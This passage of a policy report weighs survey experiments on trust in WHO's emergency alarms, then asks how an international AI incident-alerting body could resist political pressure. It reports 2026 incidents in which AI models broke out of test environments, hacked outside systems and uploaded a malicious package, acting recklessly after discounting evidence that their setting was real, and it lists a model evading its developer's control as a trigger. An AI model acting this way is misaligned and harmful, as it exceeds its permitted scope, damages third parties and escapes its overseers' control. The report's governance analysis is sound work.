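In *Assessing WHO's influence*, Matsumura, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about vaccines. In November 2020, before any government had fully approved a vaccine from the big trials, they surveyed 832 people in Canada, 1,474 in Japan and 1,001 in the United States. Each person rated ten imaginary COVID-19 vaccines and said how soon, if ever, they would take each. The vaccines varied randomly in their effectiveness, side effects and country of origin, and in whether WHO, the CDC, Oxford University or the Gates Foundation endorsed them.

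In Canada, WHO's endorsement made people willing to take a vaccine sooner, by nearly as much as raising the vaccine's protection against severe illness from 70% to 90%. In the United States, the effect was about a third the size of that of the CDC's endorsement, and in Japan it was barely detectable. WHO's endorsement mattered most when nobody else had endorsed the vaccine, and it had no measurable additional effect once the three other endorsers had done so.

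That is fairly good news for an organisation whose job is to speak first. WHO may be the only expert body with anything to say early in an outbreak, so its statements should have more influence then than they did in April 2022. But the experiment measured whether people said they would accept a free vaccine, which is different from whether they would believe a warning.

### Telling people that WHO defers to China

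Both experiments also tested how people respond to the charge that WHO is biased. In the 2022 experiment, one group read that health experts and political observers had raised concerns about WHO's "deference to the Chinese government", and that critics blamed it for declaring the emergency too slowly. Another group read that WHO employs more than 8,000 leading experts. Average trust was slightly higher in the second group, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

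The results varied somewhat by party. Political independents trusted WHO's guidance more than domestic officials' if they had read about WHO's experts, but not if they had read about China. Republicans trusted guidance from WHO about 0.2 points less than the same guidance from domestic officials, and reading about WHO's experts did not help. Oddly, Republicans who read the accusation showed no such distrust, although they should have been the most hostile group if the accusation had worked. With so many subgroups, some of these differences are probably due to chance, and the researchers want the result for independents replicated.

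Matsumura and colleagues told half of their respondents that WHO had been "sharply criticized" for "its deference to China", then asked everyone to rate WHO on a 100-point scale. The criticism made no significant difference to the ratings in two of the three countries and a tiny one in the third, so the researchers pooled the two groups.

The accusation of bias may have had little effect in these experiments because almost everyone who followed the news had already heard it by late 2020. One more sentence could hardly change the mind of someone who had already accepted or rejected it. The experiments measure the effect of hearing the accusation again, which could be much smaller than the effect of believing it, so the public may still care whether WHO is biased.

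*In International Organizations We Trust?* (Chang, Oh and Thompson, 2025) proposes an experiment that would tell Americans that WHO advises against closing borders, and vary whether the text emphasises WHO's legal authority, its broad membership or its independent expert staff. It would also compare WHO with the United Nations. The experiment would show which of WHO's features make its advice persuasive, but there are no results yet.

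### Taiwan and the Chinese vaccine

Taiwan is a harder test, because China has kept it out of WHO and many Taiwanese have reason to resent both. From 23 May to 6 June 2021, during the island's first large COVID-19 outbreak, researchers asked 950 adults whether their government should buy vaccines from abroad. The question described the vaccines as either "foreign" or Chinese, and half the respondents also read that WHO had approved them. The table shows the share in favour.

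| Vaccine | WHO not mentioned | Approved by WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign | 96% | 85% |
| Chinese | 38% | 48% |

WHO's approval raised support for Chinese vaccines by about ten points and lowered support for foreign ones by about as much. The researchers think people compare their trust in WHO with their trust in the country that made the vaccine. Approval helped Chinese vaccines among people who trusted WHO more than China, but hurt foreign vaccines among people who trusted WHO no more than the United States. The latter group may have wondered why a good American vaccine would need WHO's approval.

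The first half of this explanation is more convincing than the second. People in Taiwan who were asked about "foreign" vaccines in 2021 probably thought of American and German ones. Mentioning WHO and its vaccine-sharing programme may have reminded them that the programme also supplied Chinese vaccines. If so, they liked WHO's approval less because they were picturing a different product. The researchers also could not assign trust at random, so people who trusted WHO may have differed in other ways from those who did not.

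Still, WHO's word was somewhat persuasive even in a place with a grievance against it and on a subject where critics would expect it to favour China. Kydd's argument implies that an alarm about an outbreak in China should be even more persuasive, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Advice against travel bans

When WHO declares an emergency, it usually also advises governments not to close their borders, and this advice has produced the largest effects in the experiments. In late 2020, Kobayashi, Cilizoglu and colleagues asked 1,599 people in Britain and 1,625 in the United States to imagine living in Cascara, a fictional democracy whose neighbour has an outbreak of a new virus (*No Entry in a Pandemic*, 2023). One group read nothing about WHO. Another read that WHO recommended against border restrictions, and a third also read that Cascara had ratified the IHR and "agreed to follow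 recommendations of the WHO".

WHO's advice cut support for closing any border by 13 percentage points in Britain and 11 in the United States. With the treaty reminder, support fell by 23 points in Britain and 20 in the United States. Telling people that their own country's health system was "world-class" rather than "poor" made no difference. In Britain, the number of cases in neighbouring countries made no difference either.

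These effects are large for a sentence or two of text, but support for closure was almost unanimous to begin with. Across all the groups, only 16% of people wanted every border left open. If the groups were equal in size, that implies that about 4% of the British respondents who read nothing about WHO wanted this, compared with 27% of those who read about both the advice and the treaty. Roughly three-quarters of that second group still wanted a border closed, although they had read the strongest case against it.

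The treaty reminder also overstates the law. WHO's recommendations are not binding, so a real government could truthfully reply that it never promised to follow them. That reply might remove some of the extra ten points.

Nearly every government restricted travel in 2020 with the public's support. WHO's advice, even if it is this persuasive, could hardly have changed people's minds, because they had not heard it. Kobayashi and colleagues looked at 66 news outlets in six English-speaking countries during the first half-year of the pandemic and found almost no coverage of the advice.

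An opposition party could publicise WHO's advice, and Kobayashi and Heinrich (2025) tested the effect of doing so in *Domestic Opposition as Messengers for International Organizations*. About 3,000 people in each of Britain and the United States read a news story about a future influenza pandemic in which the government was considering a travel ban. In the story, the opposition either supported the ban or criticised it, with or without a mention of WHO's advice.

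Criticism that cited WHO lowered support for the ban by about 0.3 standard deviations more than criticism alone, a modest but clear effect. Confidence in WHO hardly changed. The opposition got no credit for citing WHO, and in Britain criticising a ban made the opposition look less competent relative to the government. So an opposition leader who wants to win an election has little reason to pass on WHO's message.

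The researchers repeated the experiment in Britain, using a hypothetical new strain of Ebola in Congo and Uganda. Citing WHO still reduced support for a ban, although the other effects were weaker when the government opposed one. Less than six months after they circulated this draft, a real Ebola epidemic in the same two countries led the United States and Canada to restrict travel against WHO's advice.

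Every influenza scenario told people that WHO had already declared a global health emergency, so the experiment can't show whether the declaration itself worried anyone. The other experiments don't show this either, since they are about vaccines, borders and hygiene. The omission is surprising because so much of the argument about WHO concerns the timing of that declaration.

### A judge from a rival power

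The clearest evidence that people discount an international body because of a foreign power comes from a survey experiment about the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that settles disputes between states. Han and Li (2024), in *Erosion of International Organizations' Legitimacy under Superpower Rivalry*, surveyed 1,451 Americans in August 2020. In the survey's scenario, another country sues the United States for breaking international law, the judges split 7–7, and the court's president casts the deciding vote against the United States.

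Han and Li told some respondents nothing about the nationality of the court's president. They told others that the president was Chinese, Jamaican, Japanese, Russian, Ugandan or British. They then asked whether respondents agreed with four statements, such as that the court is necessary and should keep making rulings, and combined the answers into a legitimacy scale from 0 to 100.

A Chinese president lowered the court's perceived legitimacy by 7.4 points. No other nationality, including Russian, had a significant effect. Han and Li conclude that Americans react to a rival superpower rather than to hostile or authoritarian states in general. However, only about a fifth of the comparison group saw the Russian judge, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect.

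They repeated the experiment in April 2021 with 659 Americans, under a new president, and found an effect of about the same size. Among 667 Britons, who read that Britain had lost the case, the Chinese judge made no difference. Since British opinion of China was also very poor at the time, dislike of China can't be the whole explanation.

A Chinese judge mattered when accusations of deference to China did not because the judge was new information, and respondents saw the judge's picture and knew that this person had decided the case against their country. The accusation against WHO was vague and already familiar, and the guidance that came with it did Americans no harm. Han and Li warn that a Chinese official who only sits on a board would probably have less effect than one who breaks a tie. An alarm about an outbreak in the United States from a Chinese Director-General would be closer to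 the scenario they tested, and a Chinese candidate is standing in the 2027 election.

### Confidence in WHO over time

Experiments measure the effect of a message, but not how many people trust WHO to begin with. *The effect of COVID-19 on public confidence in the World Health Organization* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2022) used World Values Survey answers from 44,775 people in 40 countries. Among people interviewed from 2017 to 2019, 59.1% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in WHO, compared with 75.5% of those interviewed in 2020.

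Despite this rise, Guo and colleagues conclude that the pandemic damaged confidence in WHO. They compared how confidence changed over time in badly affected countries and in less affected ones. For each standard deviation by which a country's case rate exceeded the average, the odds that someone interviewed in 2020 had confidence in WHO were 0.54 times what they would otherwise have been. If 60% of people would otherwise have had confidence, that means about 45% did.

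The comparison is weaker than the size of the sample suggests. The survey questioned different people each time, and 70% of the earlier group lived in cities and towns, compared with 48% of the later one. Much of the gap may therefore reflect which places the interviewers reached in 2020. The researchers also measured severity by each country's cases for the whole year, so a person interviewed in February counts as exposed to a wave that came in the autumn. Even if the pandemic reduced confidence, people may have been blaming WHO for the disease itself, whatever they thought of its relations with China.

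American polls are hard to compare because their questions differ. Singh, in *The American Public Trusts the WHO. That's Vitally Important*, reported that more than three-quarters of Americans trusted WHO to manage the response to COVID-19. In November 2025, two months before the United States left WHO, Verasight asked 1,000 adults which source of public health information they had the greatest confidence in (*Americans can't agree on which public-health source to trust most*, 2025). The most common answer was none of them, at 22%. International organisations such as WHO came first among the named sources with 18%, but their lead over the federal government, at 15%, was within the margin of error.

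The figures of three-quarters and 18% don't show that trust in WHO has fallen, because someone who trusts WHO a good deal may still trust a local clinic more. But the newer poll suggests that WHO's reputation in the United States has survived years of political attacks about as well as the federal government's.

### What ministers believe

The main gap in this research is that it tests the public, not the ministers and their advisers who decide how to respond to an alarm. These officials have their own epidemiologists and intelligence agencies, can read WHO's restricted information site, and in some cases have negotiated with WHO for years. A sentence about Chinese influence might matter less to them than to a voter, or they might know enough about how WHO works to take it more seriously.

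Public opinion still affects governments. Even if an elected government believes WHO, it may close a border because voters demand it. But the respondents in these experiments all lived in rich democracies. Kobayashi and Heinrich are considering running their next surveys in South Africa and Kenya, where WHO plays a larger part in public health and party loyalties are weaker.

The best evidence on governments is what they have done after past alarms. Worsnop found that many states put up barriers after the 2014 Ebola declaration, and many did so again in 2020. *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (2022) reports that the number of states restricting their borders rose after WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency and again after it began to call the outbreak a pandemic. By March 2020 every state had adopted border measures that went against WHO's guidance.

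Governments therefore seem to believe WHO's warnings but ignore its advice. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the disease was spreading quickly at the time and ministers may have been reacting to case counts or to one another. A government can also close its border without taking the threat seriously at home, as happened in February 2020.

An experiment on officials could separate these possibilities. *Who ignores the WHO?*, by Heinrich and Kobayashi, describes an American survey on travel bans that includes extra respondents who might belong to a "policy-relevant elite". The survey separates people's dislike of breaking international law from their dislike of ignoring WHO and their preference for a closed border. The conference abstract gives no results, and even people with some influence on policy are not the ministers who would receive WHO's call.

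## How far the WHO record applies to an AI alerting body

As of December 2026, no international body has the authority to declare an AI emergency. If a model escaped its developer's control, other governments would learn of it from the company, the press or an intelligence service, or by finding damage to their own computers. Designers of an AI alerting body can learn from WHO's record only where AI incidents resemble outbreaks, and the two differ in several ways.

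### Proposals and what governments say

Early proposals for international AI institutions had little to do with emergencies. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described four possible bodies in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. These would build scientific consensus, set safety standards, widen access to advanced AI and carry out safety research. The standards body might also check compliance, though Ho and colleagues thought adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult".

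The closest thing to a plan for an alerting body comes mainly from China. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports on a project the two led for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. It proposes a platform under the United Nations that would share warnings about risks and coordinate emergency responses. Governments would agree in advance on how to suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of a model or freeze flows of money. The report names WHO's Emergency Committee as the precedent.

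That precedent is much weaker than the proposal, since a PHEIC doesn't oblige any government to stop anything. If an AI body's alarm could halt a company's product, the host state would have far more reason to fight it than states have had to fight WHO's declarations. The report also describes WHO's system as a model of rapid response, which overstates its speed given how long the Ebola declaration took in 2014. In April 2026 *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* addressed the narrower question of when an incident should become an international matter.

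Britain has the most ambitious plan of any government. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The plan has four parts, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and be kept out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement does not name anyone to receive the incident reports and warn other countries.

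Britain wants this agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan needs the United States and China to join. The United States will be hard to persuade. When India's prime minister called for a global compact on AI at the G20 summit in Johannesburg, the United States had already rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control", according to Deccan Herald. In 2026, under the American presidency, the G20 produced a different kind of compact, *The AI Prosperity Compact*, which opens with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth.

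President Trump restated American opposition to AI regulation at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but news reports differ on his wording. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he opposed "robust" regulation, while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The second version is worse for an alerting body because it singles out international rules. At the same meetings, President Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

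Trump does not object to every kind of warning. In the same speech he said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Two months earlier, after a summit in Washington, he and Xi had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Officials had discussed early warnings of threats beforehand, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The White House and the Chinese government both call the channel "bilateral" in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). So both governments accept that they may need to hear about each other's incidents, but neither has agreed that anyone else should hear about them.

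### The same two host states every time

The host states of WHO's nine emergencies have ranged from Guinea to the United States. WHO can quarrel with one health ministry and still work normally with nearly all the others. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the most advanced AI models, so an AI secretariat would deal with the same two governments repeatedly. If it offended the US government over one incident, it would probably still need that government's help with the next.

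This would make anticipated pressure stronger than it is at WHO. WHO's record is also least useful on this part of the problem, because China in January 2020 is the only case of a great power hosting a PHEIC that it did not want declared.

Sometimes it would be unclear which state is the host. Suppose a criminal group in one country downloads a Chinese model, runs it on rented computers in a second country and attacks hospitals in a third. The IHR assign duties according to where an outbreak is, but each of these four governments could say that the incident is another state's responsibility. No single government could withhold all the evidence, which would weaken the pressure on the secretariat. But a treaty written like the IHR might leave no government clearly obliged to report.

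### Who reported the 2026 break-ins

The evidence of an outbreak is in patients, hospitals and laboratories, and a determined government can control most of it. In an AI incident, the developer usually holds the best evidence, such as the model itself and records of what it did. The host government may know no more than the public. Before calling for international action in November 2026, Britain's prime minister phoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their own research.

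Several companies disclosed serious incidents in 2026. OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and other developers then reported similar incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

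Meta also confirmed a break-in during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports the same about Google.

In Anthropic's four cases, the developer made the first public report, not the United States, which would have been the host state. That is encouraging compared with January 2020. An American company doesn't need its government's permission to publish an embarrassing finding, so a secretariat could learn of an incident in the United States even if the White House wanted it kept quiet. The secretariat could not rely on this in China, where the government can order companies to stay silent, as it ordered laboratories in 2020.

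But the disclosures are a biased sample, because the companies chose what to disclose, and nobody outside them knows how many similar incidents they kept to themselves. These cases were also fairly easy to admit, because they happened in tests and Anthropic could present them as lessons learned. A company whose model had shut down a foreign hospital would face lawsuits and lost customers, and its lawyers would advise it to say as little as possible. Anthropic also investigated its own models and found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. A secretariat without access to the records would have to take that finding on trust, as WHO had to take Guinea's case counts.

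Outsiders discovered at least one incident themselves, a separate one involving a Claude model that testers working for the British government reported. They could do so because they had access to the model, which most governments do not have.

### What outsiders can detect unaided

Epidemiologists can learn a good deal about an outbreak from abroad. Researchers in London, for example, estimated Wuhan's cases from three travellers. The victims of an AI system are also often abroad, but they may not be able to tell what harmed them. When attackers struck the computers of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late 2026, the prime minister said, while investigations were still under way, that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools. Even if investigators confirm that AI was used, they may not be able to tell whose model it was or whether a person was directing it.

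How much outsiders can discover depends on whether the developer has released the model. If anyone can download it, a laboratory in Nairobi can test an exact copy within hours, rather than waiting for a government to ship samples, as it might with a virus. If the developer uses the model only internally, outsiders may not know it exists. The host state and the company would then have more control over the evidence than China had in 2020, and the secretariat would have more reason to avoid offending them.

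Some proposals would leave this gap open. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers write a structured argument that a model is safe before releasing it, then report any event that weakens the argument. This is a sensible way to catch near misses, but it covers only models that a company has deployed publicly, so it would miss a model that broke out during testing before release.

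### Hours instead of weeks

WHO's fastest declaration, over H1N1 influenza, took seven days. Ortega warns that an AI-assisted cyberattack could bring down an electricity grid within hours. Existing incident-reporting rules are fast compared with WHO's declarations but slow compared with such an attack. The first four rows below come from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

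| Rule or proposal | Deadline | What the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| California law, in force since January 2026 | 24 hours | Imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York law, signed in December 2025 | 72 hours | Safety incidents |
| European Union code of practice | 2 days | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| European Union code of practice | 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breaches |
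| Ortega's proposal for the United States | 24 hours | Any event that weakens the case that a model is safe |

None of these rules provides for warning the rest of the world, but the European ones show how an outside authority can get information from an American company without asking the US government. The code is voluntary, but developers of the riskiest models who don't sign it must show another way that they meet binding obligations under European law. Companies accept European rules because they want to sell in Europe, and WHO has nothing similar to offer or withhold.

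China has domestic plans too. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and later guidance sorts incidents into four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues note that the existing measures deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security failures, not catastrophes.

A body that copied WHO's procedure would be too slow for the fastest incidents. It could wait 24 hours for the host state to verify a report and another 48 trying to reach agreement with that state, so three days could pass before any committee met, even if no deadline was missed. A host state could prevent a warning without lobbying anyone, by using the time the rules gave it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records a similar objection, that AI develops faster than institutions can respond, to proposals for an AI version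 of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate.

A fast-moving AI incident would change the kind of political pressure on officials more than the amount. Ambassadors would have less time to lobby the secretariat, so officials would be swayed less by explicit demands and more by their own fears. An official who has two hours to decide will fall back on habit, and WHO's habits in 2014 favoured the host state. Some AI incidents would last much longer, however. A stolen model might circulate for months before anyone misused it, and in that case the arguments for waiting for better evidence would resemble those made over Ebola.

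### What an alarm would cost the host

A country that reports an outbreak may at least get vaccines and money. An AI alerting body would have little to offer the United States or China for admitting a problem, since both have far more expertise than any secretariat could hire. They would therefore have more reason to stay silent than a country with an outbreak does.

An AI alarm might also do more harm to the country concerned than a WHO declaration does. Foreign governments could block a model overnight, and customers could switch to a competitor's. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so investors would react too. An alarm could also reveal what a country's most advanced systems can do, which its armed forces may want to keep secret.

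WHO can tell a host state that travel bans are unnecessary and that it will advise against them. An AI body often could not offer that reassurance. If a model is attacking hospitals, cutting off access to it may be the right response, and the body would then have to recommend the measure the host most fears. Pressure would therefore be stronger than at WHO in serious cases. It might be weaker when the fault is easy to fix, because the company could repair the model and truthfully announce that the danger had passed, which no health ministry can do with a virus.

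### Finding experts who don't work for the companies

The Emergency Committee on the new coronavirus had 16 members in January 2020, and WHO could choose them from universities and public laboratories worldwide. Sixteen equally qualified and independent AI experts would be harder to find. The 2023 proposal for international AI institutions had 11 authors, five of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI or had a contract with OpenAI. The Chinese-led report lists contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and other technology companies. Their advice may have been honest, but a committee with such ties could not credibly judge whether to raise an alarm about a member's employer.

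An AI body could exclude anyone with ties to a developer, but it would lose many of the people who understand the newest models. Ho and colleagues saw a similar problem with their proposed research institution, which might struggle to get access to models and might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful. Government institutes could also supply experts. Britain has offered other countries the services of its AI Security Institute, though a Chinese official would have reason to doubt British experts' neutrality about an American company.

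So pressure on the experts would come from AI companies, and no government would need to be involved. WHO's critics worry about what a health ministry might do to a committee member, whereas an AI expert might worry about a job, shares in a company or access to its next model.

Experts also disagree more about the danger of AI than about the danger of disease outbreaks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* contrasts the lack of international consensus on AI risk with the unified reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima. WHO's committees had difficulty applying the term "extraordinary" even to Ebola, which everyone agreed was deadly. A secretariat that wanted to avoid a confrontation over AI could always find a respectable expert who recommended waiting.

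### Two confrontations with Washington

Two cases from weapons control, both connected with the American invasion of Iraq, show better than the WHO record what happens to an official who openly defies a great power.

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects countries that have joined the treaty banning those weapons. In 2000 its member states unanimously gave him a second term, due to run until 2005. He then tried to persuade Iraq to join the treaty, which would have let his inspectors into the country. In early 2002 the United States, which paid about 22% of the organisation's budget, began a campaign to remove him.

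American officials accused Bustani of mismanagement and confrontational behaviour. He believed the real reason was that inspections would have undermined the case for war. A motion of no confidence failed in the organisation's executive council in March. The United States then called a special meeting of all member states, which dismissed him on 22 April 2002 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Because abstentions didn't count, the motion passed with the support of fewer than half of the states taking part.

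Bustani appealed to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled that his dismissal was unlawful. It held that states could not dismiss the head of an international organisation at will for political reasons, because that would destroy the independence of its staff. The tribunal awarded him his lost salary and €50,000 in damages, but he didn't get the job back. The ruling came 15 months after his dismissal, when the United States had already invaded Iraq.

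The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, fared much better. On 7 March 2003 he told the United Nations Security Council that documents supplied by the United States, which apparently showed an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, were not authentic. He added that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Vice-President Cheney said publicly that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began less than two weeks after the Security Council statement.

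The United States later opposed a third term for ElBaradei. The Washington Post reported in December 2004 that American officials had searched intercepts of his telephone calls for material they could use against him. But no other government openly joined the campaign, and the United States dropped its objection. The agency's board reappointed him by consensus in June 2005, and he and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

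ElBaradei may have kept his post when Bustani lost his because he had publicly contradicted the United States on a checkable fact, and by 2005 American investigators in Iraq had themselves found no nuclear programme. Removing him then would have meant punishing him for being right. Bustani was also little known outside his field, and a government that abstained on his dismissal risked almost nothing at home. These explanations fit the facts, but two cases can't show which mattered most.

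Bustani's case is more worrying for an AI secretariat, because a new technical body would be small, obscure and dependent on a few large contributors. Legal protection helped him only after he had been dismissed. His dismissal also shows that the United States can remove an official without persuading most governments, as long as enough of them abstain.

Both officials stood in the way of an alarm that Washington wanted to raise about another country, and neither had tried to raise one about the United States. An AI body could face that kind of pressure too, for example if American officials brought it secret evidence that a Chinese model had escaped and demanded an immediate announcement. The IAEA could expose the Niger documents as forgeries because it had staff who knew how to check them. A secretariat without its own investigators would have to choose between repeating an accusation it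 could not verify and ignoring what might be a real emergency.

### Whether rivalry would protect a secretariat

An AI alerting body would arguably be freer from political pressure than WHO. The United States and China would each want the world to know about the other's AI incidents, so if the secretariat offended one government, it would please the other. If the United States cut the body's funding over an alarm, China might make up the difference. Each government would also have intelligence about the other that it would gladly share.

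In the earlier example of a Director-General's decision, a political cost of 3 raised the threshold for declaring an emergency from 10% to 40%. If the rival's support for an alarm is worth 2 to the Director-General, the net cost falls to 1 and the threshold to 20%, so rivalry would remove most of the distortion.

But the two governments might prefer a secretariat that raises few alarms. Suppose a government loses 3 points from an alarm about its own incident and gains 2 from an alarm about its rival's. If each expects to have as many incidents as the other, both lose on average from a secretariat that announces everything. They would do better to agree, perhaps tacitly, not to push for alarms about each other. Whether they would keep to this depends on how much each dislikes being embarrassed compared with how much it likes seeing the other embarrassed, and nobody has measured that.

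Rivalry between the United States and China did not help WHO in January 2020. The United States had strategic reasons to demand an early alarm about an outbreak in China, yet Trump, who had just signed a trade agreement with Beijing, publicly praised China's transparency. Something similar could happen with AI. The summit that produced the incident channel also extended a trade truce by two months, and Wu describes Trump as remarkably warm to Xi during the visit. Relations can also change quickly. Trump's speech in Shenzhen came days after the United States moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard. A secretariat that relied on rivalry for protection would therefore be protected only some of the time.

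Even when the rivals are on bad terms, their support has drawbacks. Americans will see an alarm that Beijing has loudly demanded as a Chinese alarm, and the survey experiment with the Chinese judge suggests that they would trust it less. Each government might also reject a strong-minded head of the organisation for fear of being criticised. They could then agree only on somebody cautious, which would weaken the body before its first incident.

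The incident channel also lets Washington and Beijing avoid a public alarm, since each can warn the other privately and spare both the embarrassment. That could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. But a hospital in Brazil or a power company in Kenya would learn nothing from a private call between them. Governments outside the rivalry have the most to gain from a public alarm, and they also kept ElBaradei in his job by refusing to join the American campaign against him.

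## Safeguards for an AI alerting body, tested against the WHO record

Designers of an AI alerting body could build in protections that WHO lacked. Reformers have already proposed most of them for WHO, usually in response to Ebola in 2014 or the new coronavirus. At a minimum, then, a proposed safeguard should be one that would have led WHO to declare the Ebola emergency before 8 August 2014, or to declare a PHEIC for the coronavirus on 23 January 2020, when the Emergency Committee split. *No Time to Gamble* (Clark and Johnson Sirleaf, 2024), the follow-up to the Independent Panel's report, says the January meeting should have ended in a PHEIC.

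### Triggers fixed in advance

A fixed trigger is a condition, written down in advance, that obliges someone to act once it is met. It helps protect an alarm from pressure on officials' judgement, because a government can more easily dispute whether an outbreak is "extraordinary" than whether it has reached three countries.

The IHR set fixed triggers for notifying WHO. A state must report any case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza, whatever it thinks of the risk. It must report any other event if it answers yes to at least two of four questions: is the event serious, is it unusual, is there a risk of international spread, and is there a risk of travel or trade restrictions? The IHR have no such trigger for declaring a PHEIC. The Independent Panel asked for "clear, objective criteria" in 2021, but states left the vague definition of a PHEIC in place.

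*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* proposes triggers for AI. It puts an incident through eight criteria, which lead to an international response, a milder alert that shares information or offers help, or no action. Some events go straight to an international response:

- A model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
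- Somebody steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards.
- A model evades its developer's control.

None of these requires proof that anyone has been hurt. A company can detect that thieves have copied its model but can't see what they do with it afterwards, so if the rule required confirmed harm, the alarm would often come too late.

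The researchers applied the criteria to ten documented incidents. Five called for an international response, two for an alert and three for no action. One of the three was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, which they set aside because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. This points to a weakness in the criteria, because the first test is whether AI helped cause the incident, and a company or its government can dispute that for weeks. The IHR are broader, since they cover events "caused by or associated with" a disease.

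A simple trigger would have worked well in both WHO cases. If the IHR had required a PHEIC whenever a dangerous virus reached three countries, WHO would have had to declare one over Ebola at about the end of May 2014, ten weeks earlier than it did, because Sierra Leone had reported its first cases. It would have had to declare one over the new coronavirus by 17 January 2020, because infected travellers had reached Thailand and Japan.

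It is easy to write a good rule in hindsight. The same rule would have forced a PHEIC over MERS, which never spread widely outside hospitals, and after a few alarms like that, governments would learn to ignore the next one. A government that knows the trigger also knows exactly which number to keep down. Guinea was already reporting only confirmed cases in 2014, and a trigger based on confirmed cases would have given it an incentive to test fewer people.

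Stock exchanges use automatic triggers that stop trading when prices fall past a set limit. This works because the exchange can see the prices. An AI alerting body would usually depend on the developer to report that a trigger had occurred, and the researchers point out that developers see most of the early signs and have the least incentive to report them. Fixed triggers would therefore need a legal duty to report and some way to check that developers comply.

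### Graded alarms

A lower level of alarm should make the first warning easier to give. Officials could then give it on weaker evidence, as in the earlier example of a Director-General's decision.

States have had many chances to give WHO a lower alert level. According to Zhang and Guo, the Stocking panel raised the idea in 2015 and a review committee endorsed it in 2016, but WHO's 2018 strategic plan left it out. After January 2020, some governments proposed a traffic-light system. The negotiators' draft turned this into an "early action alert", a later text kept only non-binding "enhanced action advice", and the amended IHR contain no lower level. A review committee had concluded in 2021 that a lower level would not fix governments' failure to act.

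Opponents of graded alerts can also point to humanitarian agencies, which replaced their three emergency levels with a single yes-or-no decision in 2018. Levels can lead to more disputes, because each one gives governments another decision to contest. When WHO graded influenza in six phases, governments that had accepted the PHEIC over H1N1 still fought the move to phase 6.

A lower alert level would probably have changed what WHO said in both cases. In 2014 it would have suited officials who saw a PHEIC as a last resort, though some of them thought even calling a meeting might look hostile. On 23 January 2020 it would have given the divided committee something to agree on. It is much less likely to have changed what governments did, since most ignored the full PHEIC a week later. Tedros might also have been content to keep the lower alert after 30 January.

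States did agree to add a level above the PHEIC, the pandemic emergency. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf cite a study of the laws of 48 countries, of which 18 mention a pandemic and only eight mention a PHEIC, so the word "pandemic" may trigger more action under domestic law. But a PHEIC now looks like the lesser alarm. When WHO declared one in May 2026, it stated in the same sentence that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency, which a minister could have used as a reason to wait.

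An AI body could avoid some of this pressure by issuing its lower-level alerts often. A government that would fight a warning issued once every two years would look foolish fighting one that came every two weeks and usually concerned someone else.

### A head who may declare alone

This power lets a head who wants to raise an alarm do so even if a host state or committee objects. WHO's Director-General already has it, but it made no difference in 2014 or on 23 January 2020 because neither Chan nor Tedros used it. Tedros did use it over mpox in 2022 and Ebola in 2026.

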